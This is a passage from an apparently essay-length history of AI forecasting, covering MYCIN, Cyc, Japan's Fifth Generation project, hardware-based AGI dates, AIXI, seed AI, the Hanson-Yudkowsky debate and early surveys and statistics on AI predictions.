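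MYCIN received the most acceptable ratings, 52 out of 80, but the best faculty member received 50. This 65% was a high score because the raters disagreed so much. With only ten cases, the result supports the claim that MYCIN matched the specialists, but not that it was better. MYCIN also prescribed drugs sparingly, whereas the doctors who had treated the patients gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

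Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept such a program, and no hospital adopted MYCIN for routine care. But their study was strong evidence that a few hundred rules could capture a specialist's skill. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that competence at many useful tasks required between 50 and 1,000 rules.

### Why expert systems did not add up to common sense

MYCIN relied on a person to examine the patient, decide what mattered and type in answers to its questions. Those tasks drew on ordinary knowledge that MYCIN lacked. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin-disease program that receives a description of a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body and diagnoses measles. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later account by researchers on Lenat's project, gives the kind of fact that would prevent this mistake but that no dermatologist would think to mention: "Inanimate objects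 don't get diseases".

Another of their examples is a program that schedules the machines in a factory. Someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would realise that the machine can still hold large parts but that small ones may fall through. The program cannot infer this because its builders represented the machine only as busy or free.

Researchers had hoped to connect hundreds of expert systems into something broader. This failed because each builder had simplified the world differently, and connecting the systems took more knowledge when they covered wider subjects. Expert systems made the first-step fallacy easy to commit because each new one was a real success and looked like another piece of general intelligence, even though none contained the knowledge needed to connect them.

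### Wishful mnemonics

The names that programmers chose made this gap hard to see. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) called such names "wishful mnemonics", where a mnemonic is a name that reminds a programmer what a piece of code is for. In a passage that the blogger levon003 (2023) quotes in *Wishful mnemonics*, McDermott describes a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND. By choosing that name, the researcher assumes what he is supposed to prove, and he is likely to mislead himself more than anyone else.

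McDermott proposed calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding. He applied the same test to stored facts. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, retells his example of a program that records happiness as a state of mind by linking the symbol HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. If STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073, the program records only that HAPPINESS is a G1073. Readers had been supplying the rest of the meaning from their own knowledge of happiness. McDermott thought that even the General Problem Solver's name had caused needless excitement, and suggested "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

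Renaming a program's symbols removes the illusion that it understands them, but can't show that the program is useless. MYCIN would have prescribed the same drugs if its programmers had given every rule and symbol a meaningless name, provided that doctors could still read the questions. Wishful mnemonics therefore couldn't have biased the blinded evaluation, because the raters saw only prescriptions. But renaming "measles" to G7 makes it obvious that a program might diagnose measles in a car because it has only the symbol, without its meaning.

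In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell included wishful mnemonics among four fallacies that lead AI researchers to overconfident predictions. She applied the term to the words people use about finished systems as well as to names inside the code. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she gave the example of a program that extracts information from texts. It is natural to call this "reading" and then to assume, without checking, that the program does what human readers do.

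Her argument explains how people come to expect too much, but it doesn't indicate how long anything will take. She listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than expected, and hundreds of millions of people were using conversational AI within about three years.

### Cyc: typing in common sense

Douglas Lenat thought that the way to give programs common sense was to write it down for them. He had reached this view after building two programs. AM started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones, and its successor Eurisko did similar work in half a dozen fields. Both produced surprising results at first but then stopped finding new ones. Lenat concluded that a program learns new things by relating them to knowledge it already has, so a program with little knowledge can't learn much.

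In 1984 he began a project called Cyc at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Lenat and Feigenbaum described the plan in three stages:

1. People enter a large store of general knowledge by hand.
2. Once the store is big enough, the system adds to it faster by reading.
3. When it has learned what people know, it goes further by doing its own research.

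Cyc's proponents thought the whole programme would take three decades. They mocked colleagues who hoped for a secret ingredient of intelligence, and listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the false hopes. But Cyc was also a shortcut, because entering a great deal of knowledge by hand was supposed to make most of the remaining work unnecessary.

Reading seemed to require the store of knowledge because ordinary sentences leave so much unsaid. In "The ink is in the pen" and "The box is in the pen", a reader has to know the sizes of things to tell that the first pen is for writing and the second is for animals. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes encoding an encyclopedia's short article on coke, the fuel. The staff had to add that half a piece of coke is still coke, and that nobody would make coke from coal unless coke was worth more.

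Whether the plan could work depended on how many new facts a system could learn by reading for each fact it already stored, and nobody had measured this. If staff entered 100,000 facts a year and the system learned one new fact a year for every ten it stored, reading would add facts faster than typing once the store passed a million. If it learned only one a year for every thousand stored, the store would have to pass 100 million, which would take staff a thousand years to type at the same rate.

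Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that a store of under a million frames would be enough, where a frame is roughly an entry for one concept. They cited three estimates. An encyclopedia of 30,000 articles at 30 frames each gives 900,000. A Japanese dictionary project allowed one frame for each of 200,000 words in a few languages. Marvin Minsky guessed that people store four items an hour until adulthood, which gives about 800,000 over 200,000 hours. The agreement between these estimates is limited evidence, because each depends on a guessed rate. Lenat and Feigenbaum knew that counting the brain's connections gave far larger numbers, but thought it unclear what those meant.

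Lenat and colleagues estimated the labour just as simply, allowing one paragraph per person per day. At about 200 working days a year, 30,000 mostly one-paragraph articles would take 150 person-years. Each new article in 1985 required dozens of new common-sense frames, but they expected this to fall to about one new frame for every ten articles after the first few thousand. To their credit, they also said they would rethink the whole project if they could not represent one article of each of about 400 kinds within a few years.

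| Date | Lenat's estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | A desk encyclopedia encoded in about a decade, with 150 person-years of data entry | The team turned from encyclopedia text to the knowledge that writers leave out |
| 1986 | 350 person-years to approach success | More than 2,000 person-years by 2023, without success |
| 1987 | Under a million frames, for about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade of work | By 1995, about 100 person-years had produced 100,000 concepts and a million assertions |
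| 1995 | "Very high" hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years | In 2016 staff were still interviewing experts to add knowledge for new customers |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007 | 25 to 30 million by 2023 |

The 1986 estimate comes from Dignity Memorial's obituary *Douglas Lenat*, which calls it a vast underestimate. Another account says Lenat estimated that year that the work would take 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. If so, he was about right about the labour but wrong about what it would achieve. None of the dates in the table is for general AI itself, though journalists reported in the late 1990s that Lenat expected a "generally intelligent artifact" by 2020 or 2025.

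In a progress report also called *CYC*, Lenat (1995) described the original plan as entering a million assertions by hand to "prime the pump". His team had now entered about a million, but the system had not started to learn mostly by reading. The forecast had therefore been wrong about the shortcut itself, and not only about how long the typing would take. Lenat moved the switch to learning by reading into the next decade, and in 2001 he was hoping for help from volunteers on the internet.

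The Cyc team solved hard technical problems along the way. They dropped MYCIN-style certainty numbers because dozens of people were making up figures that nobody could reconcile. Cyc instead treated most assertions as true by default and weighed arguments for and against a conclusion. The team also divided the knowledge base into contexts, so that "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts" could be true in an office and false in an operating theatre.

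Lenat moved the project into a company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes Cyc finding a possible case of insider dealing. Cyc combined an organisational chart, which showed that two people had once sat next to each other, with its rule that people who sit together know each other. Cyc had practical uses, but Cycorp's staff still had to enter each customer's knowledge, as the builders of ordinary expert systems did.

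Lenat died in 2023. Liu estimates in *Cyc* that the project cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years to produce 30 million rules, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Cycorp's secrecy makes it hard to be sure how good the system was, but the company would have had strong reason to show that it could teach itself by reading if it could.

Shortly before Lenat died, he and Marcus argued in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) that any trustworthy general AI would have to combine language models with explicit knowledge, because a system like Cyc can show each step of its reasoning and where each fact came from. Marcus wrote in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that somebody still had to get machines to represent and reason about common sense, as Lenat had tried to do.

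Lenat's argument for typing knowledge into Cyc by hand first has fared badly. In 1995 he wrote that statistics about words could not determine who "they" refers to in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Language models, which learn from patterns in text, now resolve such cases routinely. He was right that understanding language takes an enormous amount of background knowledge, but wrong that people would have to supply it by hand before a machine could learn from text. The case for being able to audit a machine's reasoning does not depend on how Cyc turned out.

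### Japan's Fifth Generation project

MCC, which paid for Cyc's first decade, existed largely because American computer companies were afraid of Japan. In October 1981, Japanese officials and researchers presented plans for a "fifth generation" of computers at a conference in Tokyo. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the project the next year and set up an institute, ICOT, to run it. The early plans included a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. The project aimed to produce computers for processing knowledge, a narrower aim than general AI, but it relied on the same belief that knowledge and inference were the main ingredients of intelligence.

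In *Aim of the Project*, ICOT proposed "logical inference using knowledge bases" as the core operation of future computers and chose logic programming to carry it out. In logic programming, people state facts and rules, and the computer finds the steps. Given the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carol's, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can infer that Ann is Carol's grandparent without further instructions. Different processors can follow different rules at the same time, so ICOT also built parallel hardware.

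The project ran for eleven years, cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and had around 100 young engineers on its staff, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). It produced five models of parallel inference machine, the largest with 512 processors. The IPSJ Computer Museum calls the result the world's fastest and largest computer for processing knowledge, which may well be true, though few others were building such computers.

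ICOT largely met its engineering goals by delivering the hardware and the programming language, but it did not produce the translation system or other applications that had caught the world's attention. Lenat and Feigenbaum had already explained that parallel hardware would help less than people hoped, because the combinatorial explosion meant that even 512 processors could extend most searches by only a few steps. Manufacturers also had little reason to adopt the machines, since ordinary processors were improving quickly and ran existing software. ICOT eventually gave its software away.

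### How the belief spread

Other governments responded to Japan's plans long before there were any results. Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck encouraged them with *The Fifth Generation* (1983), in which they warned that the United States might lose its lead in computing.

| Programme | Years | Approximate funding | Main aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–1992 | ¥54 billion ($417 million) | Logic programming and parallel inference machines |
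| Strategic Computing Initiative, United States | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | A self-driving military vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a naval battle-management system, with the chips and software for them |
| Alvey, Britain | 1983–1988 | £350 million, including £200 million from the government | Chips, software engineering, human–computer interfaces and "intelligent knowledge-based systems" |
| ESPRIT (first phase), European Community | 1984–1988 | 1.5 billion ECU, half of it from industry | Microelectronics, software, office systems and advanced information processing |

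The link to Japan's plans is clearest in Britain. A British delegation attended the Tokyo conference, and the government then asked John Alvey of British Telecom to lead a committee on how to respond. The resulting programme put public money back into AI a decade after the Lighthill report. In the United States, managers at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, already wanted a large computing programme, and the Japanese threat helped them persuade Congress to support it. ESPRIT owed the least to Japan's AI plans, because European officials had been discussing joint research with electronics companies since about 1980 and were as worried about American firms as Japanese ones.

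The American programme alone cost more than twice as much as the Japanese project, though much of the Western money went on chips and software that had little to do with AI. The support of so many governments in 1985 was weak evidence that knowledge-based AI was about to succeed, because they had not judged it independently. Each was partly reacting to the others, and fear of falling behind would have led them to fund it whether or not the idea was sound.

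### The fall in funding and what remained

At a meeting of American AI researchers in 1984, McDermott sketched a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles failed to roll, the Fifth Generation would go nowhere, start-ups would fail and nobody would be able to get money for AI. He said he did not think this scenario, or even a milder version, was likely.

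A milder version began three years later. The market for Lisp machines, computers built for AI programs, collapsed in 1987 as cheaper general-purpose workstations caught up. That year, Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office. He regarded expert systems as little more than clever programming and cut AI budgets sharply. DARPA soon dropped the self-driving vehicle. Alvey ended in 1988 without a similar successor.

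Companies had also learned that expert systems were expensive to maintain. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation had used one called XCON (originally R1) since 1981 to work out which parts each customer's order needed. It grew to thousands of rules, and staff had to change about half of them every year as products changed. Digital still thought this worthwhile because it estimated that XCON saved tens of millions of dollars a year. A company whose system saved less could easily spend more than that on upkeep.

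XCON is one of several good reasons to think the money was not wasted. Lenat and Feigenbaum counted thousands of expert systems by 1987, in fields from geology to finance, and businesses still use software built on if-then rules. Alvey rebuilt British AI research. Strategic Computing helped to pay for early parallel computers and for road-following vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, whose researchers later worked on self-driving cars. The programme also funded Sphinx, a Carnegie Mellon system that by 1988 could recognise continuous speech from speakers it had not been trained on. Sphinx relied mainly on statistical models trained on recordings and used very little hand-entered knowledge.

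## 1993–2011: the search for one simple algorithm

By the early 1990s most AI researchers worked on narrow problems, such as recognising speech, where they could measure progress. A few people still aimed at general AI. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He meant the arrival of beings that surpass people in every intellectual and creative respect, which is a more demanding milestone than general AI. Vinge (2010) stood by the same range in *The Technological Singularity*, and it has four years left.

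### Dating general AI from hardware

A popular way to choose a date for general AI was to estimate the brain's computing power and extend the trend in computer hardware until it matched. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, because he could compare how it detects edges and movement with computer-vision programs. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to match it. The whole brain has roughly 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he chose an intermediate factor of 10,000, which gave 10 trillion (10¹³) calculations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 computer to reach it by 2030.

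The method seems to tolerate large errors, because if computing power doubles every two years, misjudging the brain's computing power by a factor of ten moves the date by less than seven years. The hardware came early. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10 trillion calculations a second in 2002, though it cost far more than $10 million, and a $500 games console did so in 2020. Neither machine brought general AI, because nobody had the software. The computation that general AI needs depends on how good the algorithms are, which a graph of computer speeds doesn't show. Moravec allowed some time for software, since he expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by 2038. Critics who say he predicted general AI for 2010 are citing his date for the hardware.

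The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), but put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure. If computing power doubles every two years, it takes 22 years longer to reach Kurzweil's figure than Moravec's. Kurzweil assumed faster growth and predicted that $1,000 would buy this much computing by 2019. A graphics card at about that price in 2019 could do roughly 10¹³ ordinary calculations a second, or 10¹⁴ of the less precise kind that AI programs often use, so his prediction was too high by a factor of at least 200.

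Kurzweil also predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by convincing people in a typed conversation that it is human. He later put the Singularity at 2045, while the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber preferred 2040, according to The Kurzweil Library's *The Future of Machine Intelligence* (2009). The 2029 date looks much more reasonable now than it did in 1999. If the date proves right, it will be despite Kurzweil's failed hardware forecast and by a different route from the one he expected, in which engineers would get the software by scanning the brain and copying its circuits.

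### One algorithm for the whole cortex

Copying the brain would be much easier if most of it worked in the same way. In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle of Johns Hopkins University proposed that every region of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, performs the same basic operation, and that one region handles sight and another touch because they have different connections. The cortex looks similar almost everywhere under a microscope, with about six layers of cells and columns of connected neurons running through them.

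Some experiments support him. Researchers at MIT rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets towards the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to the angles of lines, much as cells in the visual cortex do. In people who have been blind from an early age, reading Braille activates the visual cortex.

Jeff Hawkins, the designer of the PalmPilot handheld computer, argued in *On Intelligence* (2004) that the common operation is prediction. On his account, each region of cortex stores sequences of patterns, uses them to predict its next input, and passes inputs it fails to predict up to higher regions. If someone moved the handle on your front door by a few centimetres, you would notice as soon as you reached for it, because your cortex had predicted where it would be.

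If Hawkins was right, anyone who worked out what one small patch of cortex does could copy it thousands of times and connect the copies to cameras and microphones. He co-founded Numenta in 2005 to develop the idea. Its software was useful for jobs such as spotting unusual readings from computer servers, but it was nowhere near general AI.

Mountcastle's hypothesis does not specify the common operation. Calling it "prediction" narrows the choice only a little, because many algorithms predict their next input. The cortex is also only roughly uniform. In 1909 the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann divided it into about 50 areas based on differences in their cells, and nobody knows how many of those differences matter. Several groups announced brain-inspired systems in 2025, but neuroscientists still disagree about what the cortex's layers do.

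### A formula for perfect intelligence

Marcus Hutter, a researcher at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, asked what a perfectly intelligent agent would do with unlimited computing power, without modeling it on the brain. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) proposed a model called AIXI, which combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the actions that earn the most reward when the agent knows how its environment works. For cases in which the agent does not know, Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction predicts the next item in a sequence by considering every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far and giving more weight to shorter ones. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes Solomonoff's theory as a complete solution to prediction, except that no computer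 can carry it out.

At each step k, the agent takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. It plans as far ahead as step m. AIXI chooses its next action by this formula:

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

It is easiest to read from right to left:

1. Take every program q that would have produced all the observations and rewards so far, given the agent's actions. Give it the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
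2. For each possible future, add up the weights of the programs that predict it (the last Σ) and multiply by the total reward from step k to step m.
3. Work back from step m, adding up over what the environment might do at each step (the other Σs) and choosing the best action (each max).
4. Take the first action of the resulting plan, then repeat the calculation with the new observation and reward.

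Suppose AIXI can press a left or a right button once, and only two programs fit its experience. One is 10 bits long and predicts a reward of 1 for left and nothing for right. The other is 12 bits long and predicts nothing for left and 5 for right. The shorter program has four times the weight, so their shares are 80% and 20%. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for left and 0.2 × 5 = 1 for right, so AIXI presses the right button, even though the program that predicts a reward for it is less likely to be true. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) links the philosopher Epicurus to the rule of keeping every explanation that fits.

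Hutter (2003) argued in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", but acknowledged that it is uncomputable. AIXI would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing their next output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all such programs, so no computer, however fast, could finish AIXI's calculation.

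Hutter therefore designed a limited version, AIXItl, that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps. He showed that it outperforms any other agent with the same limits, but its computing time is proportional to t × 2^l. There are 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, about the length of 13 characters of text. A computer that tried a billion billion of them a second would take 40,000 years to make each decision. In 2011 Hutter and several colleagues published a much cruder approximation, which learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a reduced version of Pac-Man.

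The definition also has a weakness that faster computers would not fix. A program's length depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice of language can make AIXI behave disastrously. For example, AIXI could calculate that it will almost certainly never earn another reward if it departs from some arbitrary routine.

A perfect chess player is as easy to define as AIXI. It examines every continuation to the end of the game. That definition does little to help anyone write a chess program, because the hard part is playing well without examining every continuation. AIXI did help some researchers think clearly about their goal. Shane Legg, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter, co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010.

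### Seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, hoped that a machine would do most of the work of creating general AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) described a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but redesigns itself repeatedly, becoming more intelligent and better at redesigning itself, until it surpasses people. He rejected the idea that a mind needs only a few simple principles and a lot of hardware or knowledge, and he expected writing the seed to be a huge project. His plan was still a shortcut, because people would only have to build a program good enough to do the rest.

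Whether this happens depends on how quickly the improvements shrink. Suppose the first redesign makes a program 10% better. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never goes much above 20%, but if each adds slightly more, there is no limit. Yudkowsky considered Lenat's Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI, but Eurisko had stopped producing new ideas, and he had no measurements showing that a successor would keep improving.

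Some of Yudkowsky's early dates were hopes or targets rather than forecasts. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The next 100 months*, gave a "hoped-for timeline" in which an institute would announce tests of an AI in July 2007. *The Plan to Singularity* set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005, because he feared that nanotechnology would otherwise destroy humanity first. He added that this was not the most likely date. In 2001 the Singularity Institute, which he had helped to found the year before, published a forecast. Its best guess was that its AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Yudkowsky later explained that his own guess had been 2008 to 2015 and that he had widened it until an arrival outside the range seemed unlikely. This was a good way to correct for overconfidence, but the range was still too narrow.

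He has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that this retraction does not cover the forecasting errors. Garfinkel thinks that Yudkowsky mainly regretted taking so long to see how dangerous a powerful AI could be, and that as late as 2005 he believed a very small, brilliant team could build one using his latest theory. Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked unflattering examples, and Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the earliest predictions.

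### The case for a simple core

Yudkowsky defended the prospects of a small team in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. It ran on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and continued in person in June 2011, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He pictured programmers with a few deep new insights building "a brain in a box in a basement" that could then rewrite its own code. This seems possible only if intelligence has a fairly simple core, and people who believe that it does rely largely on biology:

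| Evidence | Why it suggests a simple core | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| The human genome has about 3 billion letters. At 2 bits each, that is 750 megabytes | The brain's initial design has to fit in it, along with the rest of the body's | Just 1% of the genome has room for as much information as 190,000 lines of code |
| The cortex looks similar throughout | One learning method may serve for sight, language and planning | Its areas differ somewhat, and the brain has other parts |
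| People and chimpanzees shared an ancestor about 6 million years ago, or roughly 300,000 generations | Evolution had little time to add complicated new parts, yet only people do science | The ancestor already had most of the parts, and people also have culture |

In a 2021 conversation, AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI would make a sudden leap like the one that separated people from other apes, partly over the role of culture. Ngo attributed part of the human leap to culture, which let people build on each other's knowledge. He did not expect AI to repeat the leap, because people would already be there to do whatever AI could not. Yudkowsky replied that AI would probably have sudden thresholds of its own, even if nobody could name them in advance.

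Hanson, who had worked in AI before he became an economist, thought that a mind's ability comes from a great deal of knowledge and a large collection of methods, each of which helps a little. He admired Cyc because Lenat had taken the need for knowledge seriously. If he was right, no single insight could put a team in a basement far ahead of everyone else, since its rivals would have most of the same knowledge and methods and could copy the insight.

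Garfinkel judges that the following decade fitted Hanson's side better because AI progress relied on huge amounts of data and computing power, though Hanson had not foreseen modern machine learning either. Yudkowsky conceded in 2021 that machine learning had advanced much faster and earlier than he had argued in the debate. Language models give Yudkowsky's side some support. A fairly simple training method gives them a wide range of skills, as believers in a simple core would expect, but only after they have processed an enormous amount of text.

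### Byrnes's restatement and the replies

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, revived the basement scenario in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that the cortex more or less runs one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units, and that nobody has discovered it yet. By his standard, a general AI should be able to, for example, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He believes that language models will never do this, however much their developers improve them.

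Byrnes expects researchers to need very little else once they find the right algorithm. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system. He expects it to take at most 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence, by which he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He thinks the new kind of AI will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", so between 2030 and 2050, but he gives no probability for the range and stresses that nobody knows.

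An obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that long-overlooked breakthroughs are rare, but gives wheels on suitcases as an example. He also points out that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, was not quickly proved despite a $1 million prize, and says that a hard problem may still have an elegant solution. He doubts that language models will find the algorithm, because he expects them to remain helpful research tools, much like search engines.

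Readers raised better objections in the replies to *Foom & Doom 1*. One pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developers needed years to reach today's systems. He expected weaker, more expensive versions of a brain-like algorithm to come first, probably in combination with language models. Another argued that evolution works by small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful on their own. If there are 20, researchers might build an early general AI with a few and then spend years finding the rest.

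Byrnes answered that most of this work would happen before the new systems could do anything that language models can't, so outsiders would still see a sudden jump. A reader who supported him compared the brain to a modern steam engine. Inventors developed the engine in small steps, but someone who copies one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

They also disagreed about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes cited it as a system that took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled person and very little more to go far beyond that. The reader who had mentioned the 30-page guide estimated that the second stage would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. Another critic doubted that the cortex's algorithm is still undiscovered, and suggested that the simple methods behind language models may already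 be the core Byrnes is looking for.

The brain proves that a learning system this powerful can exist and can grow from a small genome, but it doesn't show how long people will take to find the algorithm. Byrnes's dates come mostly from his impression of current research.

### "AGI" becomes a field

People who wanted to build general AI began to organise under a common name in the 2000s. Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence" to Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher who was looking for a title for a book of papers. Goertzel and others organised a workshop in 2006 and annual conferences from 2008, and a journal followed in 2009. Researchers could now publish work on general AI without persuading reviewers that the goal was respectable, but with the drawback that most of their reviewers and listeners already agreed with them.

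In *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), Yudkowsky described the early conferences he had attended. Over lunch he met the head of a major corporation's funded AGI project, who turned out to be a creationist, and realised that nobody has to pass a test before starting an AGI project. He found most attendees brighter than those at an ordinary AI conference, but not as bright as the leading AI researchers. He thought the problem had attracted the best minds in the 1950s because nobody knew how hard it was, but that by 2008 the best minds could see the difficulty and worked on something else, so AGI attracted people who couldn't see it. He therefore did not panic when yet another project promised general intelligence in five years.

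His account is another example of the selection effect, but he was not a neutral observer. He was judging rivals by his impression of their intelligence, and a few years earlier he had been as confident as any of them. He admitted that comparing himself with other would-be AGI builders had left him far too impressed with himself. One reader of the post suspected that general AI would instead grow out of small, continuous improvements to services such as Google's search engine. That was a better guess than most of the plans at the conferences, since Google's researchers later invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

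At the AGI-09 conference in Washington in March 2009, Seth Baum, Goertzel and his father Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 participants. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and 17 participants said they were actively doing AI research. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (aged eight or nine), doing Nobel-quality science and surpassing human level. The participants disagreed about the order in which AI would reach them. One thought Nobel-quality science might be easier than the Turing test, because the machine would not have to hide its superior abilities.

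The median forecasts for passing the Turing test were a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Many participants' best guesses were earlier. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), a blog post named after the article, reports that 42% expected a pass within 10 to 20 years. Chatbots have since passed five-minute versions of the test, well before 2040, but this does not settle the forecast. The organisers told any participant who asked that they should think of a one-hour conversation, which would be harder for simple chatbots to fake.

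*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that most participants favoured combining several approaches over relying on a single algorithm. But many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and they moved their dates by only a few years when asked to imagine an extra $100 billion a year in funding. (Because of a typing error, some saw $1 billion instead.) Some feared that so much money would slow research down, and several mentioned Japan's Fifth Generation project. Their doubts were probably sincere, since they stood to gain from the money, but they greatly underestimated what spending on computing power would achieve.

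Goertzel and colleagues were wrong to write that their results broadly agreed with a 2006 poll at AI@50, a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop. The poll's organisers asked academic AI researchers, few of whom worked on general AI, when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of those who answered, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said it would never happen, leaving 18% who expected it by 2056. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is harder than passing the Turing test, so the two groups may have disagreed less than the figures suggest. But people who attend a conference on building general AI are likely to be unusually hopeful about it, a difference that researchers later tried to measure.

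## 2012–2016: the first statistics on past predictions

Until 2012, arguments about the accuracy of AI forecasts mostly relied on a few famous examples. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to judge the whole record. They used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute by searching the literature back to 1950. It held 257 predictions, including arguments that AI was impossible. Ninety-five gave some kind of date for human-level AI, by which Armstrong and Sotala meant a machine with cognitive performance comparable to a person's.

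### Turning 95 statements into dates

Few of the 95 predictors had given both a year and a probability, so Armstrong reduced each statement to a single year.

| What the predictor gave | Year that Armstrong recorded |
|---|---|
| A range of years | The midpoint |
| A year with a 50% chance | That year |
| A survey of experts | The median expert's year |
| Only a date for partial AI or for superintelligence | That date, without adjustment |

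He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that under these rules, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up 50 years apart, though the speakers probably mean much the same thing.

The predicted dates often differed by 50 years, and seven were after 2100. The most common range was 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, with 34 of the 95 predictions (36%). A cynical explanation is that a date 20 years away is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove it wrong during the predictor's career.

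An honest forecaster could keep naming a date 20 years ahead. If she thinks that general AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, provided it hasn't arrived already, her median forecast is always 20 years away. She would still have to explain why decades of research had never changed her estimate.

Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012. Their waiting times looked much like those of the full set, and Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2011, all the predictions from 1980 have failed, but only the 10-year and 20-year ones from 1990 and only the 10-year ones from 2000. Half of the failures are 10-year predictions,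 compared with a third of all predictions. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter waiting times than the full set even if the way people predict never changes, so if the two sets look alike, it probably has changed.

AI Impacts compared predictions made before and after 2000 and found similar waiting times. The share of people who expected AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points between the two groups, which could easily be chance. This is weak evidence about long-run trends, because most of the predictions were made within 20 years of each other. The six predictions from before 1980 look unusually optimistic. All six gave waiting times shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. However, Michie's survey found no such optimism among ordinary researchers in 1972.

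### The Maes-Garreau law

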